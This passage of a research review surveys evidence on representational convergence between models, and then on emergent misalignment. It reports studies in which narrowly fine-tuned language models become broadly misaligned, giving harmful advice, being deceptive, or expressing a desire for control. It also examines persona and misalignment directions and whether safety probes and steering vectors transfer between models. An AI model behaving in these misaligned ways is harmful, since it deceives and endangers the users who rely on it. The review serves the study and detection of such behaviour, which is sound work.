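They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of image and caption data as Huh and colleagues. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models seem to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close they are.

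Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, in which networks converge on "shared local neighborhood relationships". They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. Models with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbours, but models can share neighbours and still differ in overall geometry. The main result of the 2024 paper still holds because it compared neighbours. The trend in CKA is much weaker after calibration, but the remaining correlation of 0.45 means it may not be entirely an artefact.

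*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper introduces a global score that ignores distances. For each model, it links all the inputs into the tree with the smallest total length, then counts the links that two models' trees share. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally rose with model size.

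They then gave each shared link less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length. At one setting, a mismatch of about 10% cut a link's weight to 37%, and the local score kept 39% of its original value and the global score 35%. At a setting ten times stricter, both kept less than 6%. Stricter requirements are bound to lower the scores, but they also flattened the increase with model size, which was not inevitable. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

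This conclusion requires the tree to be more independent of local neighbourhoods than it is. The tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up more than half of the total. This may largely explain why the tree score and the neighbour score have a rank correlation of 0.968. The evidence for weak agreement on distances is stronger, because the two teams found it in different ways.

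### Sixteen language models on 800 problems

These experiments compared language models with vision models, so they don't show how similar language models are to one another when they solve problems. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested 16 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They recorded activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model began its answer. Most of their figures are averages over the 91 pairs among 14 of the models.

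| Comparison | CKA | Layers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the decision | 0.875 and 0.274 | each model's layers, split where a probe for correctness first beats chance |
| Untrained and trained models | 0.864 and 0.612 | not specified |
| Embedding, middle and deep layers | 0.000, 0.944 and 0.917 | three depths |

Usama and Chang interpret the first row as evidence that models encode problems alike but produce answers differently. The "decision" is the first layer where a probe can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. "After the decision" means later layers at the same token, not the text of the answer.

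The three rows are hard to reconcile. The 0.612 for trained models could be an average over all layers, if a little more than half of them came before the decision. But if deep layers score 0.917, the layers after the decision should not average 0.274, unless similarity drops sharply only in the last few layers. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the claim that late layers diverge is much less certain than the size of the gap suggests.

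The zero for embeddings may come from subtracting the average. If every prompt ends with the same token, its embedding is the same for all 800 problems, so nothing remains after the subtraction. Usama and Chang attribute the zero to differences between tokenizers instead.

The finding that untrained models are more alike than trained ones is better supported. Raw CKA could be inflated in the way Gröger and colleagues describe, because there were only 800 problems and the activations had thousands of dimensions. But the neighbour score, which width does not inflate, was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). An untrained transformer assigns random vectors to tokens and mixes them almost indiscriminately, so two problems probably get similar activations when they share many words, and this could happen in any untrained model. Parra's untrained networks likewise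 scored higher than models trained on different programming languages, so such scores need an untrained baseline.

Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). Under the Platonic hypothesis, one would expect the opposite, since models that represent reality correctly should agree. The difference was large for science and misconceptions, negligible for common sense, and reversed for mathematics, where similarity was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike, but they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

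They then trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether its answer would be correct, and applied it to other models, where it was right 66% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the shared information improved predictions by about three percentage points. They don't explain how they applied a probe to a model with a different number of dimensions, so even this small gain is hard to interpret.

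Removing the directions that best predicted correctness changed few answers. The lowest figure, 1.5%, is about one changed answer, since it comes from the five problems that all 14 models solved. On a larger set of 224 problems, 5.5% changed. These results suggest that the models make little use of these directions, though the test would not have detected a nonlinear correctness signal.

### Agreement on how activations affect output

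Defenders of the Platonic hypothesis have since looked for agreement in how models use their representations. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, measured how a small change to the activations at one layer affects the final layer, on average over many texts. This gives a matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$. If $u_t$ is the vector the model uses to score the word $t$ as an output, then

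$$v_t=J_\ell^{\top}u_t$$

is the direction at layer $\ell$ that most increases the model's tendency to produce $t$, either immediately or later in the text. Murphy and Brostow calculated these directions for 1,456 words in 23 language models and compared 207 pairs of models from different families. They used a version of CKA that corrects for chance similarity.

| Directions compared | Average CKA |
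|---|---|
| Late layers | 0.78 |
| First layer | 0.50 |
| Output vectors $u_t$ alone | 0.64 |
| Trained output vectors with untrained layers | 0.57 |
| Late layers with the words shuffled | 0.002 |

Here similarity rises with depth, and training the layers adds 0.21. Both results seem to contradict Usama and Chang, but the two studies differ in several ways. Murphy and Brostow's untrained models kept their trained output vectors, so they were only partly untrained. Murphy and Brostow also compared single words, while Usama and Chang compared whole reasoning problems. Two models might use the same direction to promote *elephant* but differ in when they move in that direction. Ordinary activations for single words were also similar across models in Murphy and Brostow's data, with a CKA of 0.76, so the choice of inputs may account for much of the conflict.

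Word statistics don't fully explain the agreement. After Murphy and Brostow removed the similarity they could predict from co-occurrence counts and older word vectors, CKA was still 0.72. It rose with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off, which fits the capacity explanation only if models of that size have already learned most of what there is to share.

Murphy and Brostow next tested the directions by steering. They fitted a rotation between two language models on 6,000 words, then used it to carry a new word's direction from one model to the other. Adding a word's direction also changes the probabilities of other words, and they compared the side effects of the carried direction with those of the second model's own direction for that word. At middle depth, the correlation was 0.78 for the rotation and 0.85 for the best linear map of any kind. The rotation worked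 almost as well, so the models seem to share more geometry for these word directions than the calibrated comparisons of images and captions would suggest.

Directions from language models could also steer image classifiers that had never been trained on text. In all 437 pairs, the rotated direction for a class name made the classifier favour that class. The effect was only 23% as strong as that of the classifier's own direction, and about two-thirds of it also went to closely related classes. In image models trained without labels or text, the directions did not agree with those of language models, although the activations did align. Murphy and Brostow conclude that the agreement seems to require training that ends in words or named categories. If so, the agreement depends on the kind of task, and a shared reality alone is not enough to produce it.

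### Shared data and shared tasks

These comparisons used existing models from many developers, so they can't show why the models are alike. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare the similarity to convergent evolution and suggest that it may ultimately come from structure shared by different datasets. They concede that the apparent convergence depends on the metric. Testing their suggestion requires experiments that deliberately vary the data.

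Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small networks on datasets that shared from none to all of their examples. The networks included image classifiers and language models trained on Shakespeare or simple stories. With few exceptions, the similarity of their representations, measured by CKA, rose with the overlap, even on kinds of test data that neither network had trained on. Two laboratories that train on the same web pages should therefore expect some similarity between their models for that reason alone.

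A second set of experiments varied how many kinds of data the two models in a pair had in common. Each language model was trained on up to three collections of text, such as stories, code and textbooks. CKA again mostly rose with overlap, but two sets of image classifiers became less alike on familiar data as they shared more classes.

Sharing more collections or classes also means sharing more examples. To separate the effect of the task from that of the examples, Li and colleagues made 800,000 images that each contain a coloured shape and a digit. They trained both networks on the same images but varied how much their labels overlapped. At the lowest level, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each learned two properties, one of which they shared. At the highest level, both learned shape, digit and colour. CKA increased with each level, so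 the task affects similarity even when the images are identical.

This design has a flaw, because the tasks also became more detailed, going from 8 or 10 classes at the lowest level to 800 at the highest. Two networks might become more alike because each has to represent more of the image, whether or not their tasks overlap. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to give each network several tasks that no other network has.

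Li and colleagues also used mutual information to measure how much information the degree of overlap gives about the CKA score. It was 0.360 for shared data, 0.566 for shared tasks and 0.747 for both together. These figures can't be used to rank the causes, because the shared-task figure comes from a single type of image classifier on a single dataset and the other two are averages over several kinds of network. All the networks were small, and each pair had the same architecture.

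### One world, seven tasks

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained models on seven tasks about a "world" made up of the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. Each task is a different geometric question, such as how far apart two cities are, what angle three cities form, or whether the line between two cities crosses the line between two others. A typical training example is `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769`. The model is given only arbitrary city codes and answers, never coordinates, so any map inside it must come from training, and the experimenter knows what the true map looks like.

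Park first trained small transformers on one task each, with three seeds per task. The models learned every task well except the one on crossing lines, which they never learned. The arrangement of the cities in their activations depended on the task. Learning distances produced thread-like shapes, learning angles produced a curved sheet, and learning compass directions produced separate clusters. Linear probes could recover the coordinates from most of these models, so they contained much the same information in different geometries. CKA also varied a lot between seeds on the same task, so the differences between models came from chance as well as the task.

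Training on two or three tasks made the models much more alike. Park compared only models with no task in common, such as one trained on distances and triangle areas and another trained on two other tasks. In the later layers, their average CKA levelled off at about 0.85. Models trained on the same tasks from different seeds also became more alike. Higher accuracy can't explain the change, because the single-task models were already accurate.

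Shared tasks can't explain the similarity either, so training on several tasks is enough to make these models similar. This is the best evidence so far for the first of Huh's three causes. The similarity also doesn't seem to come from the architecture, since the model that failed to learn the line-crossing task had a CKA near zero with the others. Every model trained on that task and at least one other learned it, including the model Park trained on all seven tasks. In the seven-task model, a world map was visible in the main directions of the activations without any probe.

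Park calls the evidence partial, since all the models had the same architecture. They also learned about the same cities under the same codes, and every task depended on the same two coordinates. Two corpora of ordinary text describe overlapping but different parts of the world, and many of the tasks they involve don't depend on a common set of coordinates, such as English verb agreement and Chinese word order. The experiment shows that models can converge when different data describe one simple world, but it doesn't show how much of natural language is like that.

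The effect of further training on a shared map also depended on the task. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the seven-task model on questions about them. When the model learned about the new cities through angles, it could also answer other kinds of question about them, but when it learned through distances, it could answer only questions about distance. When Park fine-tuned on several tasks together, including a task like distance made the model worse at placing the new cities on its existing map. These harmful tasks tended to be the ones whose single-task models had been least similar to the others, even though the seven-task model had originally learned all the tasks together.

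## Misalignment learned from different harmful datasets

When Park taught one model about new cities, the result depended on the fine-tuning task. Safety researchers have run similar experiments in which they fine-tune copies of one model on different harmful datasets, each about a single narrow subject. The copies often start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Because several kinds of data cause it, researchers can ask whether the mechanism is the same each time. Datasets of bad advice on different topics appear to change a model in much the same way, but the evidence on insecure code is mixed.

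### Narrow data with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a separate set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, so what the code implied about its author's intentions seems to have mattered.

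Other researchers have produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports it in GPT-4o trained on incorrect answers in eight fields, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so a loss of safety training does not fully explain it.

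Researchers usually measure the effect by having another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes garbled text.

Different harmful datasets can produce similar overall rates of misalignment but different kinds of bad behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception and discrimination. They scored each change on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley's eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Some of these differences may be chance, because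 the team used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset. But Wang and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in GPT-4o. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

### Comparing misalignment directions

To compare mechanisms, researchers often calculate a misalignment direction for each fine-tuned model. They average the model's activations over its misaligned answers, do the same for its aligned answers, and subtract the second average from the first. The table shows three invented models with only two activations each.

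| Invented model | Average on aligned answers | Average on misaligned answers | Misalignment direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | (1, 1) | (4, 5) | (3, 4) |
| Financial advice | (0, 2) | (4, 5) | (4, 3) |
| Insecure code | (1, 4) | (5, 1) | (4, −3) |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions $u$ and $v$ agree, whatever their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

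Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. All three directions in the table have length 5. The similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/25 = 0.96 between the medical and financial directions, 0 between the medical and code directions, and 0.28 between the financial and code directions.

We can also use the similarity to predict the effect of ablating one model's direction in another. Ablation replaces each activation vector $h$ with $h-(h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$, where $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1. Ablating the medical direction in the financial model shrinks the gap between its misaligned and aligned averages from 5 to 1.4. In the code model the gap stays at 5, because the code direction is perpendicular to the medical one.

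Real models have thousands of activations per layer, and random directions in a space that large are nearly perpendicular. In the model Nadaf studied, which has 5,120 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.014 in magnitude. But fine-tuning does not move activations in random directions, so a fair baseline has to be higher.

### Agreement between advice datasets

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence for a shared mechanism. Soligo and colleagues compared directions from models fine-tuned on different datasets, and the cosine similarities were mostly above 0.8, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026). Ablating a direction from one fine-tuned model also suppressed misalignment in others. Syed (2026) notes in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting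 and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* that all of these models belonged to one family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

Nadaf found similar agreement in a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. Training three copies on medical, financial and sports advice shifted their activations in nearly the same direction. After Nadaf removed the part of the shift common to all three, their similarity score was 0.90, compared with a baseline of 0.11 for random modifications of the model.

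Different components could produce similar directions. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the components responsible in three copies of a smaller Qwen2.5 model, trained on the same three kinds of advice. They ranked the attention heads of each copy as follows.

1. Calculate the misalignment direction at layer 23 from 50 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer.
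2. Run the original model on each question, but replace the output of one attention head with that head's output in the fine-tuned copy.
3. Measure how far the replacement moves the activations at layer 23 towards the misalignment direction, and repeat for all 368 heads in the earlier layers.

Three heads appeared in the top five for all three copies. If each top five were drawn at random, all three would share even one head only about once in a thousand comparisons. But some heads may rank highly in every copy because they strongly affect almost any direction at layer 23. Li and Subramani found that even unrelated tasks can share many circuit components. Ranking the heads of a copy fine-tuned on harmless data in the same way would show how many of the three recur without misalignment.

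Haseeb and Tahir then reversed the replacement. As each copy wrote answers, they replaced the outputs of its own top five heads with the outputs those heads would have given in the original model.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, no change | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
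| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random sets came from the same layers as the selected heads, so the selected heads clearly matter, especially in the financial and sports copies. But only three of each copy's top five heads are common to all the copies, and the table does not show how much those three contribute by themselves. The test also used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each.

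The researchers transplanted outputs between the copies only for the shared heads, and measured how strongly each copy preferred a prepared misaligned answer to an aligned one. Replacing the outputs of a copy's three shared heads with the original model's weakened that preference. Using another copy's outputs instead restored between 59% and 119% of the lost preference. The shared heads therefore have partly interchangeable effects, but the medical copy generated all the prepared answers, so the test may have favoured its style. All three copies also used the same training seed.

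### Personas from before fine-tuning

A popular explanation for this agreement is that fine-tuning strengthens a persona, meaning a representation the model already has of some type of character. Web text contains many villains, con artists and bad advisers, and a model has to represent them to predict that text well. If fine-tuning then rewards harmful medical advice, it can strengthen a general representation of a malicious speaker, which makes that advice more probable but also changes the model's answers on other subjects.

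Wang and colleagues looked for such representations with a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's activations. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity increased most after harmful fine-tuning, and steered the model with each. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment, which they named the toxic persona, usually responds to offensive speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from misaligned versions made them less misaligned. The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across all the advice datasets and insecure code.

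In the same study, however, each dataset activated its own mixture of the ten most effective features, and the mixture for insecure code was the most unusual. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. The team suspects the code data stood out because it was generated by a different procedure.

Nadaf tested the persona explanation by looking for the persona in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same text twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful, so any difference in activations came only from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas, including code, and summarised the differences in each area with four directions. The sets of directions from different areas overlapped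 by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random sets.

When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout training on harmful data, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding them to the original model without fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, the model trained without these directions did not learn the narrow bad behaviour either. The intervention may have removed its ability to represent any reckless character, in which case the result would be weak evidence about why the behaviour spreads. Removing the directions only after fine-tuning cut misalignment by just 36%, so the finished model may also produce misaligned answers in other ways.

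### Disagreement between advice and code

Li and colleagues extended the comparison of directions to datasets with a different format. The advice data read like ordinary conversation, whereas the insecure code data consist of programs for the model to complete. The researchers also used a dataset of unusual aesthetic preferences, which are harmless in themselves, though training on them can still cause emergent misalignment. They then rewrote the medical and aesthetic data as programming tasks with the same content. The table gives average cosine similarities for copies of two base models, Olmo 3.1 and Qwen2.5, each with 32 billion parameters.

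| Base model | Datasets compared | Cosine similarity | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
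| Qwen | medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

In the Qwen comparison, format seems to matter more than topic for the misalignment direction. When the content changed from medicine to taste but the format stayed conversational, the directions still had a similarity of 0.80. When only the format changed, the similarity was 0.46, and when both changed, it was −0.12. The two datasets rewritten as code were not compared with each other. If their directions were also alike, models might typically become misaligned in one way on conversational data and in another on code.

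The code format also produced less misalignment than the advice format, by 52.5% on average across the models and datasets that Li's team tested. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) likewise found that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. They also report that internal signs of misalignment from earlier studies did not consistently track misaligned behaviour during training.

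In a second test, Li's team ablated directions in the Olmo copy trained on medical advice. Without ablation, 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Ablating that copy's own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code copy raised it to 15.28%.

The simple picture above doesn't explain why the rate rose, because the two directions are almost perpendicular, and in that picture ablating a perpendicular direction changes nothing. The ablated direction might carry information that helps keep the medical copy aligned, or removing almost any direction at that layer might disturb the model. We can't distinguish these explanations because Li's team did not compare the result with ablating random directions. Nadaf did make such a comparison for their interventions, as did Haseeb and Tahir.

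### Can both results be right?

The low similarity between advice and code may partly result from how researchers calculate the directions. Models trained on insecure code often insert code unprompted. After Syed fine-tuned small models from four families on such data, 37% to 66% of their answers contained code or references to insecure programming, mostly in response to questions about other things. If a model's misaligned answers contain more code than its aligned ones, its misalignment direction will partly capture the difference between code and prose. This would lower its similarity to the direction from a medical model even if both models relied on the same persona.

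Noise could also lower the similarity. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions at an average rate that rounded to zero. A direction based on very few misaligned answers is unreliable, and errors in it pull the cosine towards zero. Suppose two separate estimates of the code direction had a similarity of only 0.3, and two estimates of the medical direction had a similarity of 0.9. If the underlying directions were identical, we would still expect the code and medical estimates to have a similarity of about $\sqrt{0.3\times0.9}=0.52$. Noise would have to be much worse than this to explain a result of −0.04 by itself.

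The two teams also measured different things. Wang's team found one feature that increased in both code and advice models, while Li's team compared entire directions, which can include many features. Suppose a medical model's direction is (1, 3, 0) and a code model's is (1, 0, 3), where the first number is a shared persona and the others are specific to each dataset. Their cosine similarity is only 0.1, even though training strengthened the persona equally in both models. Subtracting that persona could reduce misalignment in both, as subtracting the toxic persona did in GPT-4o. The evidence is therefore consistent with a shared feature plus larger differences that depend on the data. Nobody has shown that this happened in Olmo, and testing it would require looking for the persona feature directly in the code and medical copies.

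The evidence for agreement is also limited because the studies overlap in their models and training data. Soligo's team, Nadaf, and Haseeb and Tahir all used Qwen2.5 models, and the last two studies used the same three kinds of advice. Haseeb and Tahir published after Li's team but did not include code among their datasets, so the shared heads they found do not resolve the disagreement.

We also lack the usual baseline for chance variation, which is the similarity between copies trained on the same dataset from different seeds. This baseline matters most for insecure code, because two copies trained on it might hardly resemble each other.

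### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, strongest on questions that the original model represents in a similar way to the training data. They ran the original model on the fine-tuning prompts and averaged its activations to get a centre, $c$. The distance of a new question with activations $h$ is then

$$d=1-\cos(h,c)$$

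They applied this to 822 questions that people had asked chatbots, all of which a malicious model could answer harmfully. After fine-tuning, closer questions received more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of base model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Researchers can calculate the distance before any harmful training because it depends only on the original model.

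This would explain why format matters. The questions used to detect misalignment mostly ask for advice or opinions, so they are closer to conversational data than to programming tasks. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly found that misalignment spread more easily to new topics than to new tasks. For example, when tested as tutors in other subjects, models trained on harmful tutoring were much more misaligned than models trained on harmful critiques. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also reports that a model's activations before fine-tuning can predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions will be afterwards.

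The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts individual answers, because Li's team first averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at similar distances and used the layer where the correlation was strongest. For the advice datasets, closer questions also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more freedom to say something harmful, but open-endedness did not explain the result for insecure code. Rewording a question or adding a few random tokens to the end could considerably change how harmful the answer was, and distance did not predict these changes.

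Li's team argue that their results refute the persona explanation. They instructed four original models to behave as evil characters, and the correlation with distance averaged only −0.08, compared with −0.75 for copies of the same models trained on insecure code. A fine-tuned model therefore does not behave like one that has been told to be evil. But the correlation for the instructed models varied widely, from −0.66 in Olmo to 0.69 in Gemma, a Google model. An instruction to be evil also applies to every question, whereas fine-tuning could strengthen a persona mainly on questions that resemble the training data. In that case, distance would predict where the misalignment appears and the persona would determine what form it takes. The experiment rules out a persona that is equally strong on every question, but not one that is stronger on questions close to the training data.

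### Shared ancestry

Every comparison of directions above is between copies of one base model. Their agreement may be due more to this common starting point than to any general effect of harmful data, just as closely related bacteria tend to adapt in similar ways. If the base model already has a direction for malicious characters, training on each dataset only needs to strengthen it. The copies would then have inherited the direction and converged only on using it.

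There is good evidence that models acquire such directions early. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy from checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions but could still steer the finished chat model, so a fairly low similarity doesn't rule out a common effect on behaviour. The results were broadly the same in Apertus, a multilingual model trained on a different data mixture.

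The models fine-tuned on medical advice and insecure code started from the same base model, so the disagreement between them must come from the fine-tuning or the measurement. If the difference is larger than chance, it is stronger evidence that internal mechanisms depend on the fine-tuning data than a mismatch between unrelated models would be.

### Other base models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for evidence of the persona explanation in four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and security, and compared the result with a version trained on harmless answers in the same field. In all four models, harmful training strengthened features for jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and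 role-play. It weakened features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant.

The models match only in the broad kinds of feature involved. Steering one Gemma model with its most effective feature, which represents a harmful jailbreak persona, made 62% of its answers misaligned. In Qwen, the most effective feature represents a Machiavellian strategist, and steering with it made only 16% of answers misaligned. The researchers also chose which features to test by reading their descriptions for themes reported in earlier studies, which favours familiar results. Their choices were still informative, because random features from the same strongly shifted group almost never caused misalignment in the three models where the team tested them.

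Vetter's team then searched a million web pages for text that activates the most important features and found many descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Models trained on different corpora could have similar personas because such writing is common across the web, much as seasonal words can produce the same circle of months in different models. The personas would then be contingent on a kind of text that most large corpora contain.

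Fine-tuning on the human-written pages mostly made the models incoherent rather than misaligned, even after the team turned the pages into answers to invented questions. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, fine-tuning on these made up to 10.8% of a model's answers misaligned, with little loss of coherence. Either the structure of the answers or the model-written phrasing must matter, which again suggests that both the form and the subject of the data affect the outcome.

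Whether a model develops emergent misalignment also depends on the base model, in ways that nobody can yet predict reliably. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently across seeds in only two of 12 open models. On a scale from 0 to 1, Domingues and colleagues measured an average increase in bad behaviour of 0.565 for Ministral 3 and 0.001 for Qwen3.8. Part of Ministral's score may reflect a general loss of ability, and the fine-tuning method changed fewer of the relevant parts of Qwen3.8 because of its unusual design. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, while Domingues's team found no clear relationship with size.

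None of these comparisons shows that two unrelated models use the same misalignment direction. Syed tried to transfer directions between four model families, and they worked no better than random directions in the receiving model. But that experiment counted code in the answers instead of harmful content, so it is weak evidence about whether unrelated models share a misalignment direction.

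## Moving safety probes and steering directions between models

Syed's attempt to move misalignment directions between model families was one test of the larger hope that researchers can find a dangerous feature in one model and use it in many others. That hope rests on five claims:

1. Independently trained models learn the same features.
2. Features that matter for safety, such as harmfulness and deception, are among the shared ones.
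3. Models act on those features, so changing a feature changes behaviour.
4. Researchers can find the match between two models cheaply.
5. All of this will still hold for future models trained on other data.

A probe that only raises an alarm can work even if the model doesn't use the feature it detects, but steering requires the model to use the feature. Transfer between models fine-tuned from the same base doesn't require convergence, since the models can inherit the same features from that base.

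### Model stitching

To find out whether two models share features, researchers can try to translate between them. In model stitching, they run the same text through both models, record the activations at one layer of each, and fit a linear map that predicts one set from the other. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two models' activations on the same token, the maps in the two directions are

$$h_B\approx h_AP_\uparrow+b_\uparrow,\qquad h_A\approx h_BP_\downarrow+b_\downarrow$$

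A steering vector $v$ from model A becomes $vP_\uparrow$ in model B. The constant $b_\uparrow$ cancels because a steering vector is a difference between activations. To reuse a probe from model A, researchers map model B's activations into model A's space and apply the probe there.

We can try this on the two invented models from the CKA example. Model A places *cat*, *dog*, *car* and *bus* at (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and model B places them at (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). Halving the first number and doubling the second turns A's activations into B's exactly. In model A, the vector from the average vehicle to the average animal is (4, 0). The map turns this vector into (2, 0), the same result we get by calculating it directly in model B.

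These two models had a CKA of only 0.47, but stitching succeeds because a linear map can stretch a space as well as rotate it. This makes it a more lenient test of shared geometry than a rotation. A linear map between two spaces of 2,000 dimensions also has four million adjustable numbers, so it can fit coincidences, and researchers have to check it on text they did not use to fit it.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) stitched together a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. To test each map, they ran text through the first layers of one model, mapped the activations into the other model, and finished the computation there. The table gives the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct next token, so lower is better.

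| Model pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Start in smaller, finish in larger | Start in larger, finish in smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen's team considers these losses close enough to the original models' losses to support a weak form of universality, but no combination did better than the smaller model alone. When the computation started in Gemma 2B and finished in Gemma 9B, the typical probability of the correct token was about 60% lower than in Gemma 9B alone.

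On eight classification tasks, probes trained on the smaller Pythia model and applied to mapped activations from the larger one were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model itself.

To test steering, the team calculated vectors that make one Gemma model answer in a particular European language, then mapped them to the other. For some languages the mapped vector worked as well as the second model's own vector, and for others it hardly worked. It tended to work better for more common languages, possibly because the team fitted the maps on general web text, which contains few examples of the rarer ones. The same problem could affect rare behaviours such as deliberate deception. The team also did not fit the maps on chat-formatted text.

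### Features that fail to transfer

Chen and colleagues also examined which features of GPT-2 small carry over to GPT-2 medium. They had another language model rewrite sentences to keep their structure but change their meaning, so that *I bought apples, bananas, and pears* might become *John fostered cats, dogs, and fish*. They classed features that are active on both sentences, such as one for the last comma in a list, as structural, and features that are active only on the first, such as one for food, as semantic.

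Structural features transferred fairly consistently. Semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly. The ones that transferred badly may be specific to the smaller model, or GPT-2 medium may represent the same concepts at another layer or in a form that a linear map misses. Harmfulness and deception are semantic features, so they may transfer badly even if features transfer well on average.

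How well two models match also depends on the layer. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) paired the SAE features of Gemma 2 2B and 9B by how closely their activity correlated, then scored from 0 to 1 how well the paired sets aligned. The best match, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger, scored 0.73. Early layers scored about 0.35, and the last layer tested in the larger model averaged 0.37.

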